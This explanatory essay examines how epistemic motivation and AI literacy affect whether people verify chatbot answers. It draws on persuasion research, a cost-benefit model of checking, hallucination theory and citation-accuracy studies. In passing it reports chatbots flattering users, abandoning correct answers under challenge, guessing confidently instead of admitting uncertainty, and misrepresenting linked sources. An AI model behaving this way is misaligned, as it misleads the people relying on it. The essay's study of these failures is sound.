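# How epistemic motivation and AI literacy affect whether people check AI answers

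## What do epistemic motivation, AI literacy and scrutiny mean?

Generative AI systems, such as chatbots, produce text that reads smoothly whether or not it is true. People can use an answer as it stands or check it first. Researchers in psychology, education and human–computer interaction have studied who checks, and when. In one account, this depends on two differences between people, epistemic motivation and AI literacy. Epistemic motivation is roughly the willingness to put effort into getting things right. AI literacy includes knowing how developers train AI models, what data they use and where the models fail.

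*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 review for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes a hypothetical user who asks a chatbot for an accomplished Canadian singer and gets the answer "Johnny Cash", who was American. Suppose the user is a teacher writing a quiz, and the answer includes two confident, true sentences about Cash's deep voice and long career.

The teacher has several chances to catch the mistake. She may already know that chatbots hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible statements that are false or have no basis in their sources. She may remember that Cash came from Arkansas. If she doesn't, she could still wonder why a Canadian sang so much about American prisons. She could look Cash up, which takes less than a minute. If she has a doubt but no time to settle it, she could drop the question from the quiz. The error reaches the quiz only if all of these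 fail, and they can fail for different reasons. Passi and colleagues report that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an output as signs that it is accurate, so a polished answer makes failure more likely.

### Epistemic motivation

Epistemic motivation is a term from the psychology of group decisions. *Motivated information processing in group judgement and decision making* (De Dreu, Nijstad and van Knippenberg, 2008) proposed a model in which epistemic motivation drives how far people seek out new information, attend to it, encode it and later retrieve it. The model separates this from social motivation, the weight people give to their own interests and to other people's, which governs what kind of information they take in. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, applied the idea to chatbots. They define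 it as a willingness to put cognitive effort into forming rich and accurate beliefs rather than settling for a superficial or premature judgement. The definition doesn't include ability, so a motivated person can work hard on an answer and still get it wrong.

Epistemic motivation can be a lasting trait or a response to the situation. *From Integrated Care to Integrating Care* (Kee, Nies and colleagues, 2023) applies the 2008 model to teams in health and social care. It lists time pressure, background noise and fatigue among the things that lower epistemic motivation, and encouragement to think critically among those that raise it. A 2011 review of the same model, *Group creativity and innovation*, adds accountability as a situational factor, and openness to experience and aversion to ambiguity as personality factors. Kee and colleagues read earlier research as suggesting that circumstances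 tend to matter more than personality, though that research was about collaboration, not checking a machine's answers. If the same holds for chatbots, the teacher who looks Cash up on a Sunday afternoon may well not do it when rushing to start class on Monday morning.

Studies usually measure the trait by questionnaire, and two scales are common. Need for cognition is the tendency to seek and enjoy effortful thinking. It concerns willingness more than ability, and *Let's Get Out of Here!*, a study of teams in an escape room, describes its correlation with intelligence as only modest. It is a useful but indirect measure of epistemic motivation, because someone may dislike hard thinking in general and still care a great deal about getting a child's medicine dose right.

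Need for closure is the wish to get a definite answer quickly. Viola, Tosoni and colleagues (2015), in *Need for Cognitive Closure Modulates How Perceptual Decisions Are Affected*, describe people high in it as prone to "seize" on information that lets them make a judgement and then "freeze" on that judgement. A fluent chatbot answer is an obvious thing to seize on. Viola and colleagues argue against treating need for closure as the opposite of need for cognition. Need for cognition concerns how much a person thinks, while need for closure concerns the motive behind that thinking, especially the desire to stop.

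Their own experiment shows why the difference matters. They asked 55 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was drifting, and used response time to measure effort. People low in need for closure spent longer when the dots were harder to read, whether or not points were at stake. People high in it spent longer when points were at stake, but not when the dots were harder to read. So people with a strong wish for closure still made an effort, but for a different reason. The groups were small, judging dots is very different from checking a chatbot's answers, and the people who took longer were no more accurate.

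In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, a much larger survey, Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026) had 3,025 Italians sort news headlines into real and fake. People higher in need for cognition did slightly better, as expected, but the link was weak, with a plain correlation of 0.057. People higher in need for closure also did slightly better, although they are usually thought to be more susceptible to misinformation. I would not rely on this result, because it appeared only after the researchers adjusted for political orientation, conspiracy beliefs and other factors, and the plain correlation was 0.002. They suggest that being asked to tell true from false made participants afraid of being wrong, but they did not measure that fear. Chatbot users usually aren't asked to tell true from false.

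### AI literacy

*What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) defines AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI technologies critically, communicate and collaborate with AI, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. Most later work starts from this definition, which draws on a review of 150 documents. The paper lists seventeen competencies, none of which requires programming. Three bear directly on the teacher's problem: knowing which kinds of problem AI handles well or badly, knowing that computers often learn from data, and knowing that the training examples affect the results. Others, such as recognising the sensors on a device, have little to do with checking a chatbot. Someone can therefore be quite literate about AI overall but lack the competencies that would have helped in the Johnny Cash example.

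Some of this knowledge also goes out of date. In 2020, Long and Magerko listed most tasks involving creativity or the transfer of knowledge among those that people still did better than AI. A user who learned that list then and never updated it would have trouble guessing where a current model fails.

Their list also predates the mass use of chatbots and does not include hallucination. *Generative AI Literacy* (2024), which proposes its own twelve competencies, criticizes existing frameworks for not separating generative models from predictive ones. The difference matters greatly for checking because a predictive model returns a label or a score, such as a credit rating, whereas a chatbot writes paragraphs that can mix true and false statements. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026) presents one of the most recent attempts to fill these gaps, RAIL-Ed, a framework for training schoolteachers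 that covers hallucination, dependence on prompts, risks to what people know and believe, and AI-related inequality. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of generative AI literacy, and *GLAT* (2024) describes a comprehensive one as still elusive.

*GLAT* is a test of generative AI literacy, so it measures tested literacy, which is what people show they know on questions with right answers. Many studies instead measure self-rated literacy by asking people how much they know about AI. People who overrate their knowledge will look literate on a self-rating but not on a test, so a finding about self-rated literacy may not hold for tested literacy.

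Knowing about AI is also different from knowing the subject of the question. AI literacy mostly helps people recognize which answers deserve suspicion, while subject knowledge lets them tell whether a particular answer is false. A country music fan would spot the Cash error without knowing how a language model works. A machine learning engineer with no interest in music might be wary of the answer but unable to say what was wrong with it.

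*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up. Their legal training did not prevent the mistake, presumably because invented cases can look like real ones. Knowing that chatbots fabricate citations might have led them to look the cases up. Having facts about the subject to hand does help people reject wrong answers, though they still accept many. In an experiment that Passi and colleagues summarise, people who saw relevant background facts agreed with 47% of the wrong AI outputs, against 61% for people who did not.

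### Trust, reliance, scrutiny and verification

Trust is the expectation that the AI will be right, and reliance is acting on its answer or adopting it, though everyday speech does not separate the two. Ibrahim and colleagues treat trust as a psychological state and reliance as behaviour. They stress that their relation is not linear, since people also rely on AI to save time, reduce their workload, avoid risks or explore what it can do.

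A person can therefore distrust an answer and use it unchecked. The teacher thinks "Johnny Cash" sounds off but leaves the question in the quiz because the class is coming in. A magazine fact-checker, on the other hand, may fully expect the chatbot to be right and still look up every name because the job requires it. So a survey of how much people trust AI does not measure whether they check its answers.

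Scrutiny means evaluating an answer before accepting it, whether by thinking it through, as when the teacher wonders about the prison songs, or by verifying it. Verification, or checking, means comparing the answer with outside evidence, such as an encyclopedia, an expert or the document that the chatbot cites. Lau and colleagues also use "verification" to cover weighing alternative interpretations. They add that verification is not always hard work, because it can become a habit with practice. Someone with the habit may check an answer even when their motivation is low.

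Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" is not verification in the narrower sense, because it brings in no outside evidence. It can even make the answer worse. The review by Passi and colleagues notes that the models of 2024 often wrongly apologised and changed their answers when users challenged them. In the review's example, a model gives the correct location of the Taj Mahal, then says it is in Australia after the user challenges it.

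### Two kinds of error

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. To measure either, researchers need a set of answers they know to be right or wrong. For example, a user who accepts six of ten wrong answers and rejects one of ten right answers has an overreliance of 60% and an underreliance of 10%.

Now suppose a warning about AI errors makes her more suspicious, and she accepts six right answers and three wrong ones. Her overreliance has halved, but her underreliance has risen from 10% to 40%, and she still makes the correct decision on 13 answers out of 20. She has only become less willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Better judgement would mean accepting fewer wrong answers while continuing to accept the right ones.

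| User | Accepts, of 10 right answers | Accepts, of 10 wrong answers | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct decisions, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 9 | 6 | 10% | 60% | 13 |
| More suspicious | 6 | 3 | 40% | 30% | 13 |
| Better at telling them apart | 9 | 3 | 10% | 30% | 16 |

Blanket suspicion does more harm as AI gets more accurate. If 90 answers in 100 are right, the suspicious user makes 61 correct decisions and the discerning user makes 88, while someone who accepts everything makes 90. Checking is still justified in that case because accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one rarely do equal damage. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much damage, the total is 50 units for accepting everything, 51 for blanket suspicion and 24 for discernment. The ratio is probably higher than five for a legal brief that cites invented cases.

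These rates describe outcomes, and scrutiny is only one of their causes. A user may reject a wrong answer without checking it because she already knew it was wrong, or check an answer carefully and still accept a wrong one. Passi and colleagues also report an objection to scoring people by outcomes. If a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person does well to follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Many chatbot answers are also partly right, which a simple count of right and wrong answers cannot capture.

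### The claim

Epistemic motivation and AI literacy together determine how much and how well people scrutinise AI answers. Motivation leads people to make the effort, and literacy helps them focus it where errors are likely, so each should have less effect without the other.

The second sentence predicts an interaction effect, in which the effect of one factor changes with the level of another. For example, knowledge of AI might reduce overreliance only among motivated people. This is a stronger claim than that both factors help, since each could help by a fixed amount whatever the level of the other. Lau and colleagues, whose Critical Thinking in AI Use scale combines these ideas, describe a different relation, in which motivated people find out how models work and where they fail, and what they learn helps them judge the answers. Motivation and knowledge would then tend to occur in the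 same people even if neither changed the effect of the other. Distinguishing these possibilities requires studies that measure motivation and knowledge in the same people and then record what they do with right and wrong answers.

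## Why might motivation and knowledge have to work together?

The idea that careful evaluation needs both willingness and ability comes from research on persuasion. Psychologists wanted to know when people weigh an argument and when they go by who is making it. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, proposed that people do both, under different conditions. In systematic processing, they try to understand and judge the arguments. In heuristic processing, they apply a rule of thumb, such as "experts are usually right", to something easy to notice. The rule of thumb takes less effort but is less reliable, so Chaiken expected people to use it when saving effort mattered more to them than being right.

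In one of Chaiken's experiments, about 200 students read an interview with a university administrator. He either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as a switch to trimesters. Some students expected to discuss the same topic later, and the rest expected a different one. Those who expected to discuss it changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no difference. The other students were influenced by his likability but not by the number of arguments. The experiment changed what people paid attention to, but it measured their opinions and didn't test whether motivated readers would have caught a false argument.

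It also varied only motivation. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) traces how the heuristic-systematic model developed, including its 1999 restatement by Chen and Chaiken. In the developed model, effortful evaluation requires ability as well as motivation, including enough knowledge and time. People tend to go by simple cues when they know little about a topic, are in a hurry, or don't care about it.

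The elaboration likelihood model, which other psychologists developed independently, also says that careful thinking requires both motivation and ability. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) lists personal relevance, personal responsibility and need for cognition among the influences on motivation, and distraction and prior knowledge among the influences on ability. Petty and Cacioppo add that a highly motivated person who lacks ability may have to fall back on cues such as the credibility of the source. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) objected to dividing persuasion into two routes and treated cues and arguments as two forms of evidence, but in their alternative the depth of thinking also depends on motivation and mental capacity.

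Motivation without ability can do harm. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment in which people read a description of a new answering machine, either from *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, or from a leaflet by the discount store Kmart. When the arguments were a mixture of strong and weak, motivated readers thought about them carefully, but the source's reputation biased their thoughts. A motivated chatbot user who can't judge the content may likewise think hard about an answer but be swayed by its confident tone.

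Lau and colleagues apply the model to chatbots and treat fluent language and an authoritative tone as cues of this kind. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) review work on why these cues mislead. Readers take a well-structured argument as a sign that its writer understands the subject, but AI can produce such an argument without that understanding. Welzel and Vincent's own experiment used only accurate AI suggestions, so it did not test whether polished writing makes people accept errors.

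According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, people use a rule of thumb only if it comes to mind and seems reliable in that situation. AI literacy could make smooth writing seem a less reliable sign of accuracy, since people would know that chatbots write just as smoothly when they are wrong. But an experiment they summarise suggests that such knowledge has an effect only when people are motivated to use it. Students learned that, in a poll of either 10 or 1,000 people, 80% of their fellow students supported or opposed a new exam. Those the exam would affect gave more weight to the larger poll, while the others treated the two polls alike. Presumably nearly all the students knew that a larger poll is more reliable, but only those with something at stake used that knowledge.

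### When people stop

The heuristic-systematic model also explains when people stop thinking. Under its sufficiency principle, people prefer to spend as little effort as possible, but they keep thinking until they are as confident as they want to be. Motivation raises the level of confidence they want. AI literacy can make them less confident in a fluent answer and can show them how to gain the confidence they still lack.

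Suppose a fluent answer leaves most users 97% sure that it is right, but leaves users who know about hallucination only 80% sure. An unmotivated user who wants to be 70% sure accepts the answer in either case. A motivated user who wants to be 95% sure checks it only if she knows about hallucination, because otherwise she is already 97% sure. In this example, neither motivation nor literacy leads users to check without the other.

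This result depends on the numbers: if literacy cut confidence to 60%, even the user who wants only 70% would think further. Maheswaran and Chaiken found something similar in 1991. People with an unimportant task processed information systematically only when parts of it conflicted, whereas people with an important task did so whether or not it conflicted. So a strong enough reason for doubt can make up for weak motivation, at least when the reason is in front of the person. General knowledge about AI is probably a weaker prompt, because the user has to remember it while reading an answer that looks fine.

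A gap in confidence does not guarantee that a user will check an answer well either. A user who doesn't know how to verify an answer may reread it, or ask the chatbot whether it is sure, and feel more confident without having learned whether the answer is right. People can also think hard for reasons other than accuracy. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe defence motivation, the wish to protect a view one already holds, which leads people to think selectively. A student whose essay depends on a chatbot's claim may work hard to find reasons to keep it.

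### Checking as a cost and a benefit

A simple inequality makes the same argument in terms of costs and benefits. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance, as the user believes it, that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss the user would avoid by finding it, and c is the cost of checking. For example, a shopkeeper asks a chatbot for a tax deadline. A late return would cost $200, and looking up the deadline takes about $5 worth of time. She thinks the chatbot has a 5% chance of being wrong and that she has an 80% chance of spotting the error if she looks. The expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.8 × 200, or $8, so it is worth the $5.

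| Shopkeeper | p | d | L | Expected gain | Does checking pay at c = 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.05 | 0.8 | 200 | 8 | Yes |
| Believes errors are rarer | 0.01 | 0.8 | 200 | 1.6 | No |
| Cares only about a loss of 50 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 50 | 2 | No |
| Checks badly | 0.05 | 0.3 | 200 | 3 | No |
| Cares less and checks badly | 0.05 | 0.3 | 50 | 0.75 | No |

The last row shows why motivation and knowledge might have to work together. If someone teaches this shopkeeper to check well, the gain rises to $2, which is still too little to justify checking. If someone persuades her to care about the full $200 instead, it rises to $3, which is also too little. With both changes, it rises to $8.

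L depends mainly on motivation, and it covers both the practical stakes and how much the person minds being wrong when nobody will notice. p and d depend mainly on AI literacy, although knowing the subject also raises d, and motivation can raise it by making people check more thoroughly. An AI-literate user's p should be accurate, but a high p isn't necessarily a sign of literacy, because a nervous beginner may expect far more errors than there are. c depends on both motivation and literacy, because someone who knows where to look checks faster and someone who enjoys effortful thinking minds the work less.

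Under this inequality, plenty of one factor can make up for a shortage of the other, unless one of the terms is close to zero. If a late return cost $400, for example, even the shopkeeper who checks badly would gain $6 by checking.

Like the sufficiency principle, the inequality sets a level of confidence in the answer above which checking stops. That level is 1 − c/(d × L), which is about 97% in the starting case and 87.5% for the shopkeeper who cares only about $50. In the heuristic-systematic model, people who check badly still want more confidence but can't get it, whereas under the inequality, checking is no longer worth the trouble for them.

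Formal models of work with AI use a similar product. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) multiplies the chance that the AI is wrong by the chance that the worker detects the error and by the value of correcting it, then subtracts the cost of checking. The value of correcting an error depends on whether the worker can produce a correct answer and on the cost of redoing the task, so finding an error is worth little to someone who can't correct it.

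Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the terms from real data, using one clinician who read chest X-rays with and without AI. The AI alone matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 36.8% of cases, and the clinician working with the AI did so in 39.5%. Under their model, these results imply a detection rate of about 9%, far below the 80% in the shopkeeper example. But there were only 38 cases, and the two percentages differ by a single X-ray, so the estimate could easily be far off. They present it as an illustration of the method, not a test of the model.

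Experiments can test whether people behave as if they weighed these terms. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice and not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. They had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI and varied how difficult the mazes and the AI's explanations were. Explanations reduced overreliance on harder mazes but not on easy ones, because following the explanation was much less work than solving a harder maze alone. This supports the role of c, although people can see directly from a maze explanation whether the AI is right, which they often can't do with a chatbot's explanation.

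A survey of 432 students in China comes closer to ordinary chatbot use, but it measured intentions to check rather than actual checking. *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (Du, 2026) asked about beliefs that resemble the four terms. Students reported more motivation to protect themselves from AI errors if they thought errors would have serious consequences (L), thought they were likely to be affected (p), believed that checking works and that they could do it (d), and found checking less burdensome (c). This motivation predicted the intention to check. The standardised links between the beliefs and motivation were modest, between 0.17 and 0.24 in absolute size.

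Du's main analysis added the effects together, so it could not show whether they multiply. A second analysis found three combinations of beliefs that went with a strong intention to check, and each included both protection motivation and the belief that checking works. That fits the idea that people need both, but the evidence is weak. One motivation question, for instance, was whether students felt motivated to use AI content cautiously, which is nearly the same as whether they intend to check it. Du also did not observe whether students checked AI answers.

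### What changes as models make fewer errors

As models improve, the error rate p falls and checking is worthwhile less often. The shopkeeper breaks even on checking when the error rate is about 3%. If the true rate falls to 1%, a $5 check is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than $625, and at 0.1% only when it would cost more than $6,250. A well-informed user would therefore check less often and miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

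Knowing where the errors are then becomes more valuable than knowing how common they are. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong overall, but 5% of questions are of a risky kind that the model gets wrong 15% of the time. A user who knows only the average would expect each check to save $1.60, less than the $5 it costs, and would check nothing. A user who recognises the risky questions would expect to save $24 by checking each of those. Over 100 answers, she would make five checks, spend $25 and avoid an expected loss of $120.

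The same applies within a long answer. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how much checking a document needs if it is equally likely to contain two false claims or none. A reader who checks claims at random and finds nothing wrong must have checked 5 out of 10, or 40 out of 80, to be 80% sure that the document is clean. To be 90% sure, she must have checked 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80. If she knew that any false claims in the 80 would be among ten citations, she would need only 5 checks instead of 40 to be 80% sure. This is perhaps the clearest case for AI literacy, provided that what she knows is still true of the model she is using.

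In the model by Huang and colleagues, better AI can also make some people's work worse. Workers who are bad at spotting AI errors may hand over tasks they used to do more accurately themselves, because doing so saves effort. A more capable AI increases the range of workers for whom this happens. Some improvement in checking skill can have the same effect if it persuades workers to start using the AI before they are skilled enough to catch its mistakes. A short course in AI literacy could therefore increase reliance on AI without making that reliance much safer, though this is a prediction from the model, not an observed result.

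### When not checking is reasonable

Nobody can check everything they read. Petty and Cacioppo quote a 1975 paper by Miller and colleagues, who warned that scrutinising every message we disagree with would take our attention away from the demands of daily life. This warning applies even more to chatbots, which can produce text much faster than anyone can verify it.

In an example from *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026), the AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, yet accepting every answer unchecked is the best choice on average. Biswas therefore judges users mainly by regret, which is how much worse they do than someone who makes the best choice given the true error rates.

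The shopkeeper's inequality leaves out the option of ignoring the answer, which can also be reasonable. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a theoretical model of how readers deal with AI-written papers, includes this option. Suppose the user gains 20 units from using a right answer, loses 200 from using a wrong one, and uses up 5 on a check that always shows which it is. In such a model, the user should ignore answers that are less than 25% likely to be right, accept those that are more than 97.5% likely to be right, and check the rest. If a check uses up more than about 18 units, the user should either accept the answer or ignore it without checking. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), which studies less and more demanding ways of verifying AI reasoning, also finds that the more demanding check is worthwhile only in an uncertain middle range. So literacy that makes people very suspicious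 could lead them to ignore answers instead of checking them.

One good reply to the objection is that the person who decides whether to check may not be the one who bears the loss. Suppose a wrong figure costs an employee $50 in embarrassment and the employer $200 in refunds. In the shopkeeper's position, a $5 check would save the employee only $2 on average, but it would save the employer $8. Huang and colleagues show that workers can behave rationally and still check too little for their institution. More knowledge about AI would not solve this, because the employee already has the facts right.

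The other reply is that the user's estimate of p may be wrong and stay wrong. In Biswas's model, people learn the truth about an AI answer only when they verify it, and using answers without verifying them gives people a noisier and overly optimistic impression. A shopkeeper who believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 5% won't check, so she may not find out until she is fined. Her decision is reasonable given what she believes, but it costs her $3 per answer on average. Literacy could help by giving her a better initial estimate.

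A low rate of checking doesn't by itself show that people are lazy or ignorant about AI. Researchers can learn more from whether people check the answers that most need it.

### Four causal accounts

Motivation and literacy could both be related to better scrutiny for different reasons. The table lists four causal accounts and the pattern each predicts.

| Account | Pattern across people | Effect of changing one factor |
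|---|---|---|
| The two multiply | Literacy is more strongly linked to catching errors among motivated people | Teaching about AI helps mainly people who are motivated |
| The two add | The link with literacy is equally strong at every level of motivation | Teaching helps motivated and unmotivated people equally |
| Motivation leads to learning | Motivated people know more, and among people with equal knowledge motivation makes little difference | Teaching helps everyone, while a sudden rise in motivation does nothing until people have had time to learn |
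| Trust carries both effects | Among people with equal trust, neither factor makes much difference | Changing trust directly has the same effect as changing either factor |

Suppose people with little motivation and little AI literacy catch 20% of wrong answers. If the effects of the two factors simply add, each might raise this by 15 percentage points, so people with both would catch 50%. If the factors strengthen each other, either one alone might raise it only to 25%, while people with both would catch 60%. A study that reported only that both factors help on average would not show which pattern holds.

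Whether the two factors interact can also depend on the scale. Suppose people with neither factor catch 10% of errors, people with either one catch 20%, and people with both catch 40%. Literacy then adds 10 percentage points among unmotivated people and 20 among motivated people, so there is an interaction in percentage points. But literacy doubles the rate in both groups, so there is no interaction in ratios. The inequality has the same property, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. Researchers need to say in advance which scale they care about. Percentage points are the natural choice for someone who wants to know how many errors a course would prevent.

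Lau and colleagues favour the learning account. They argue that AI systems are opaque and change quickly, so people have to seek out an understanding of them and don't gain it just through use. This plausibly explains who becomes AI literate, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. In one of the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, overreliance fell when correct answers earned more money, even though people learned nothing about how AI works from being paid more.

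That result is also hard for the trust account to explain, since a larger reward doesn't make the AI less accurate. In the inequality, trust corresponds roughly to 1 − p. Literacy can change trust by correcting the user's estimate of how often the AI is wrong. Motivation works mainly through L, so it can lead people to check an answer they expect to be right. Trust may therefore explain much of literacy's effect on checking but little of motivation's.

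More than one of these accounts could be true. Motivated people might learn more about AI and also make better use of what they learn. A survey taken at a single moment can't easily separate the accounts, because checking answers may also improve people's AI literacy by showing them how often the AI is wrong.

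## What should a user know about training, data and failures?

Knowing about AI helps people check an answer when they can use that knowledge to decide which part to doubt and where to look. For example, a hypothetical parent preparing for a school meeting in December 2026 asks a chatbot how much safer the road will be, "since the law requires a 20 mph limit outside schools". The chatbot replies that a 2019 study by Hartley and Osei found 42% fewer injuries under such limits, and puts a link after the figure. It adds that the city council set aside money for twenty new schemes last month. The answer contains a citation, a figure and a recent event, which tend to go wrong for different reasons.

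### Training

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which teaches it to write similar text. In post-training, developers adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers and automatic rewards for things like solving a problem correctly.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would produce false statements even if all the training text were true. They start from a task that is in some ways easier than writing, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. For a pile that is half valid statements and half errors, they prove that

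error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. They argue that δ is small after pretraining. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.003. A model that missorts 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore get almost 20% of them wrong, or more, when it writes them.

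A model can learn spelling from other words because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. It needs to have seen that birthday in training, preferably many times. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. When they asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, without web search, each made up a different one.

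An obscure road safety study's authors, year and title are also arbitrary facts, so the parent should look for the Hartley and Osei study in a library catalogue or a search engine. Asking again in a new chat might expose a guess, as it did with the birthdays, but getting the same names twice would not show that the study exists.

The theorem covers models straight after pretraining, and developers could in principle train a finished chatbot to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots still guess because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of getting a date right, it can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know". If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had more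 than a 50% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to stop penalizing expressions of uncertainty in the main tests, instead of adding more special tests for hallucination.

People's ratings can have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews evidence that they also prefer answers that agree with them, which can make a model sycophantic (too ready to agree with or flatter the user). The parent should therefore give little weight to the chatbot's confident tone. She would also do better to ask whether 20 mph limits reduce injuries, because her original question, how much safer her road will be, assumes that they do.

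Researchers disagree about how far hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a 2024 proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. These claims can both be true, because the proof counts anything other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". A useful chatbot has to answer some questions and decline others, and current models differ greatly in how well they do this.

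### Data

Developers publish little about what is in their training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. Anthropic's web crawler skips pages that need a password. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, mentions only "diverse datasets" and filtering. The parent can't look up whether the Hartley and Osei study was in the training data, and even if it was, the model may not describe it accurately.

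The training data also ends at a cutoff date, which for Fable 5.1 is June 2026. If a council voted in November, after the cutoff, the model could get that information only from the web or a document that the parent supplied. It may also be weak on events from just before the cutoff, since less text about them would have existed by then.

So the parent needs to know whether the chatbot looked the vote up or answered from memory. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 prompts to four models that could all search the web. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58%, Grok-4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. In ordinary use, questions about travel led to a search more often than questions about health. Someone who switches chatbots or topics may therefore go from looked-up answers to recalled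 ones without noticing.

Searching usually helped. On a five-point scale of factual accuracy, GPT-5.3-chat averaged 3.50 on the prompts it chose to search for, against 2.81 on the same prompts with search turned off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with search, 3.29 against 3.41, but that drop may not mean much because the automated judge came within one point of human raters only 67–77% of the time. All four models scored higher on the prompts they chose to answer from memory, presumably because those were easier. So the lack of a search is not in itself a bad sign, unless the claim concerns events as recent as last month.

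The link after the 42% also needs checking. A chatbot that searches retrieves several pages, writes an answer from them and from what it learned in training, and attaches links to some of its sentences. This process doesn't guarantee that a sentence came from the page linked beside it. Amani and colleagues found that some claims came from pages the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. Others came from none of the retrieved pages, and these were often inaccurate.

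In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often links fail in this way. They asked ten models with web search 11,200 real questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, then compared 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to. In 30.6% of cases, the model's sentence misrepresented the page. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable kind of source for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. These problems are harder to notice than an invented reference because the link opens a real page.

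The models also had different weaknesses. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable kind of source only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. For a small Claude model, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A GPT-5 user would therefore gain most from reading the linked passage, and a user of the Claude model from asking who wrote the page. GPT-5 is now an old model, so the exact rates have probably changed. The team could retrieve only 58% of the linked pages, and it used another language model as the judge, though that judge agreed well with human raters.

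Suppose the parent's link opens the real study and the page contains the figure 42%. She reads the sentence around it and learns that the roads in the study also had speed bumps, whereas her school is getting only signs. She would have missed this if she had only searched the page for "42." A quick search is still worth doing, because Seo and colleagues found that in most failures, nothing on the page supported the claim.

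### Failures, old and new

The table shows how six common failures could appear in the parent's conversation. Each is a separate possibility, and a real answer might contain none of them.

| Failure | In the parent's conversation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Hartley and Osei never wrote such a study | Look up the authors and title outside the chatbot |
| Real source, unsupported claim | The roads in the study also had speed bumps | Read the passage around the figure |
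| False premise accepted | No law requires a 20 mph limit outside schools | Look up the law, and ask again without the premise |
| Stale fact | The council has since cancelled the schemes | Find the council's most recent page on them |
| Conflicting sources merged | One study found 60%, another found 24%, and the chatbot reports 42% | Open both studies and compare them |
| Uneven skill | The chatbot does the arithmetic correctly with the wrong number of accidents | Check the inputs separately from the reasoning |

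AI models still often get facts wrong when they answer hard questions from memory. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test updated in October, asks specialist questions without web search and subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22 of every 100 questions wrong and left about 10 without a full answer. In June, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, ranked first for recalling facts but only 15th for not making them up.

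The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread, because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not get right. It shows how often the model guesses when it doesn't know. For Fable 5.1 the rate is about 69%, or 22 out of 32. The lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. At that rate, a model that knew the answers to 60 out of 100 questions would give fewer than two wrong answers. A user has much less reason to check what such a model answers from memory, provided it does as well on the user's own kind of question.

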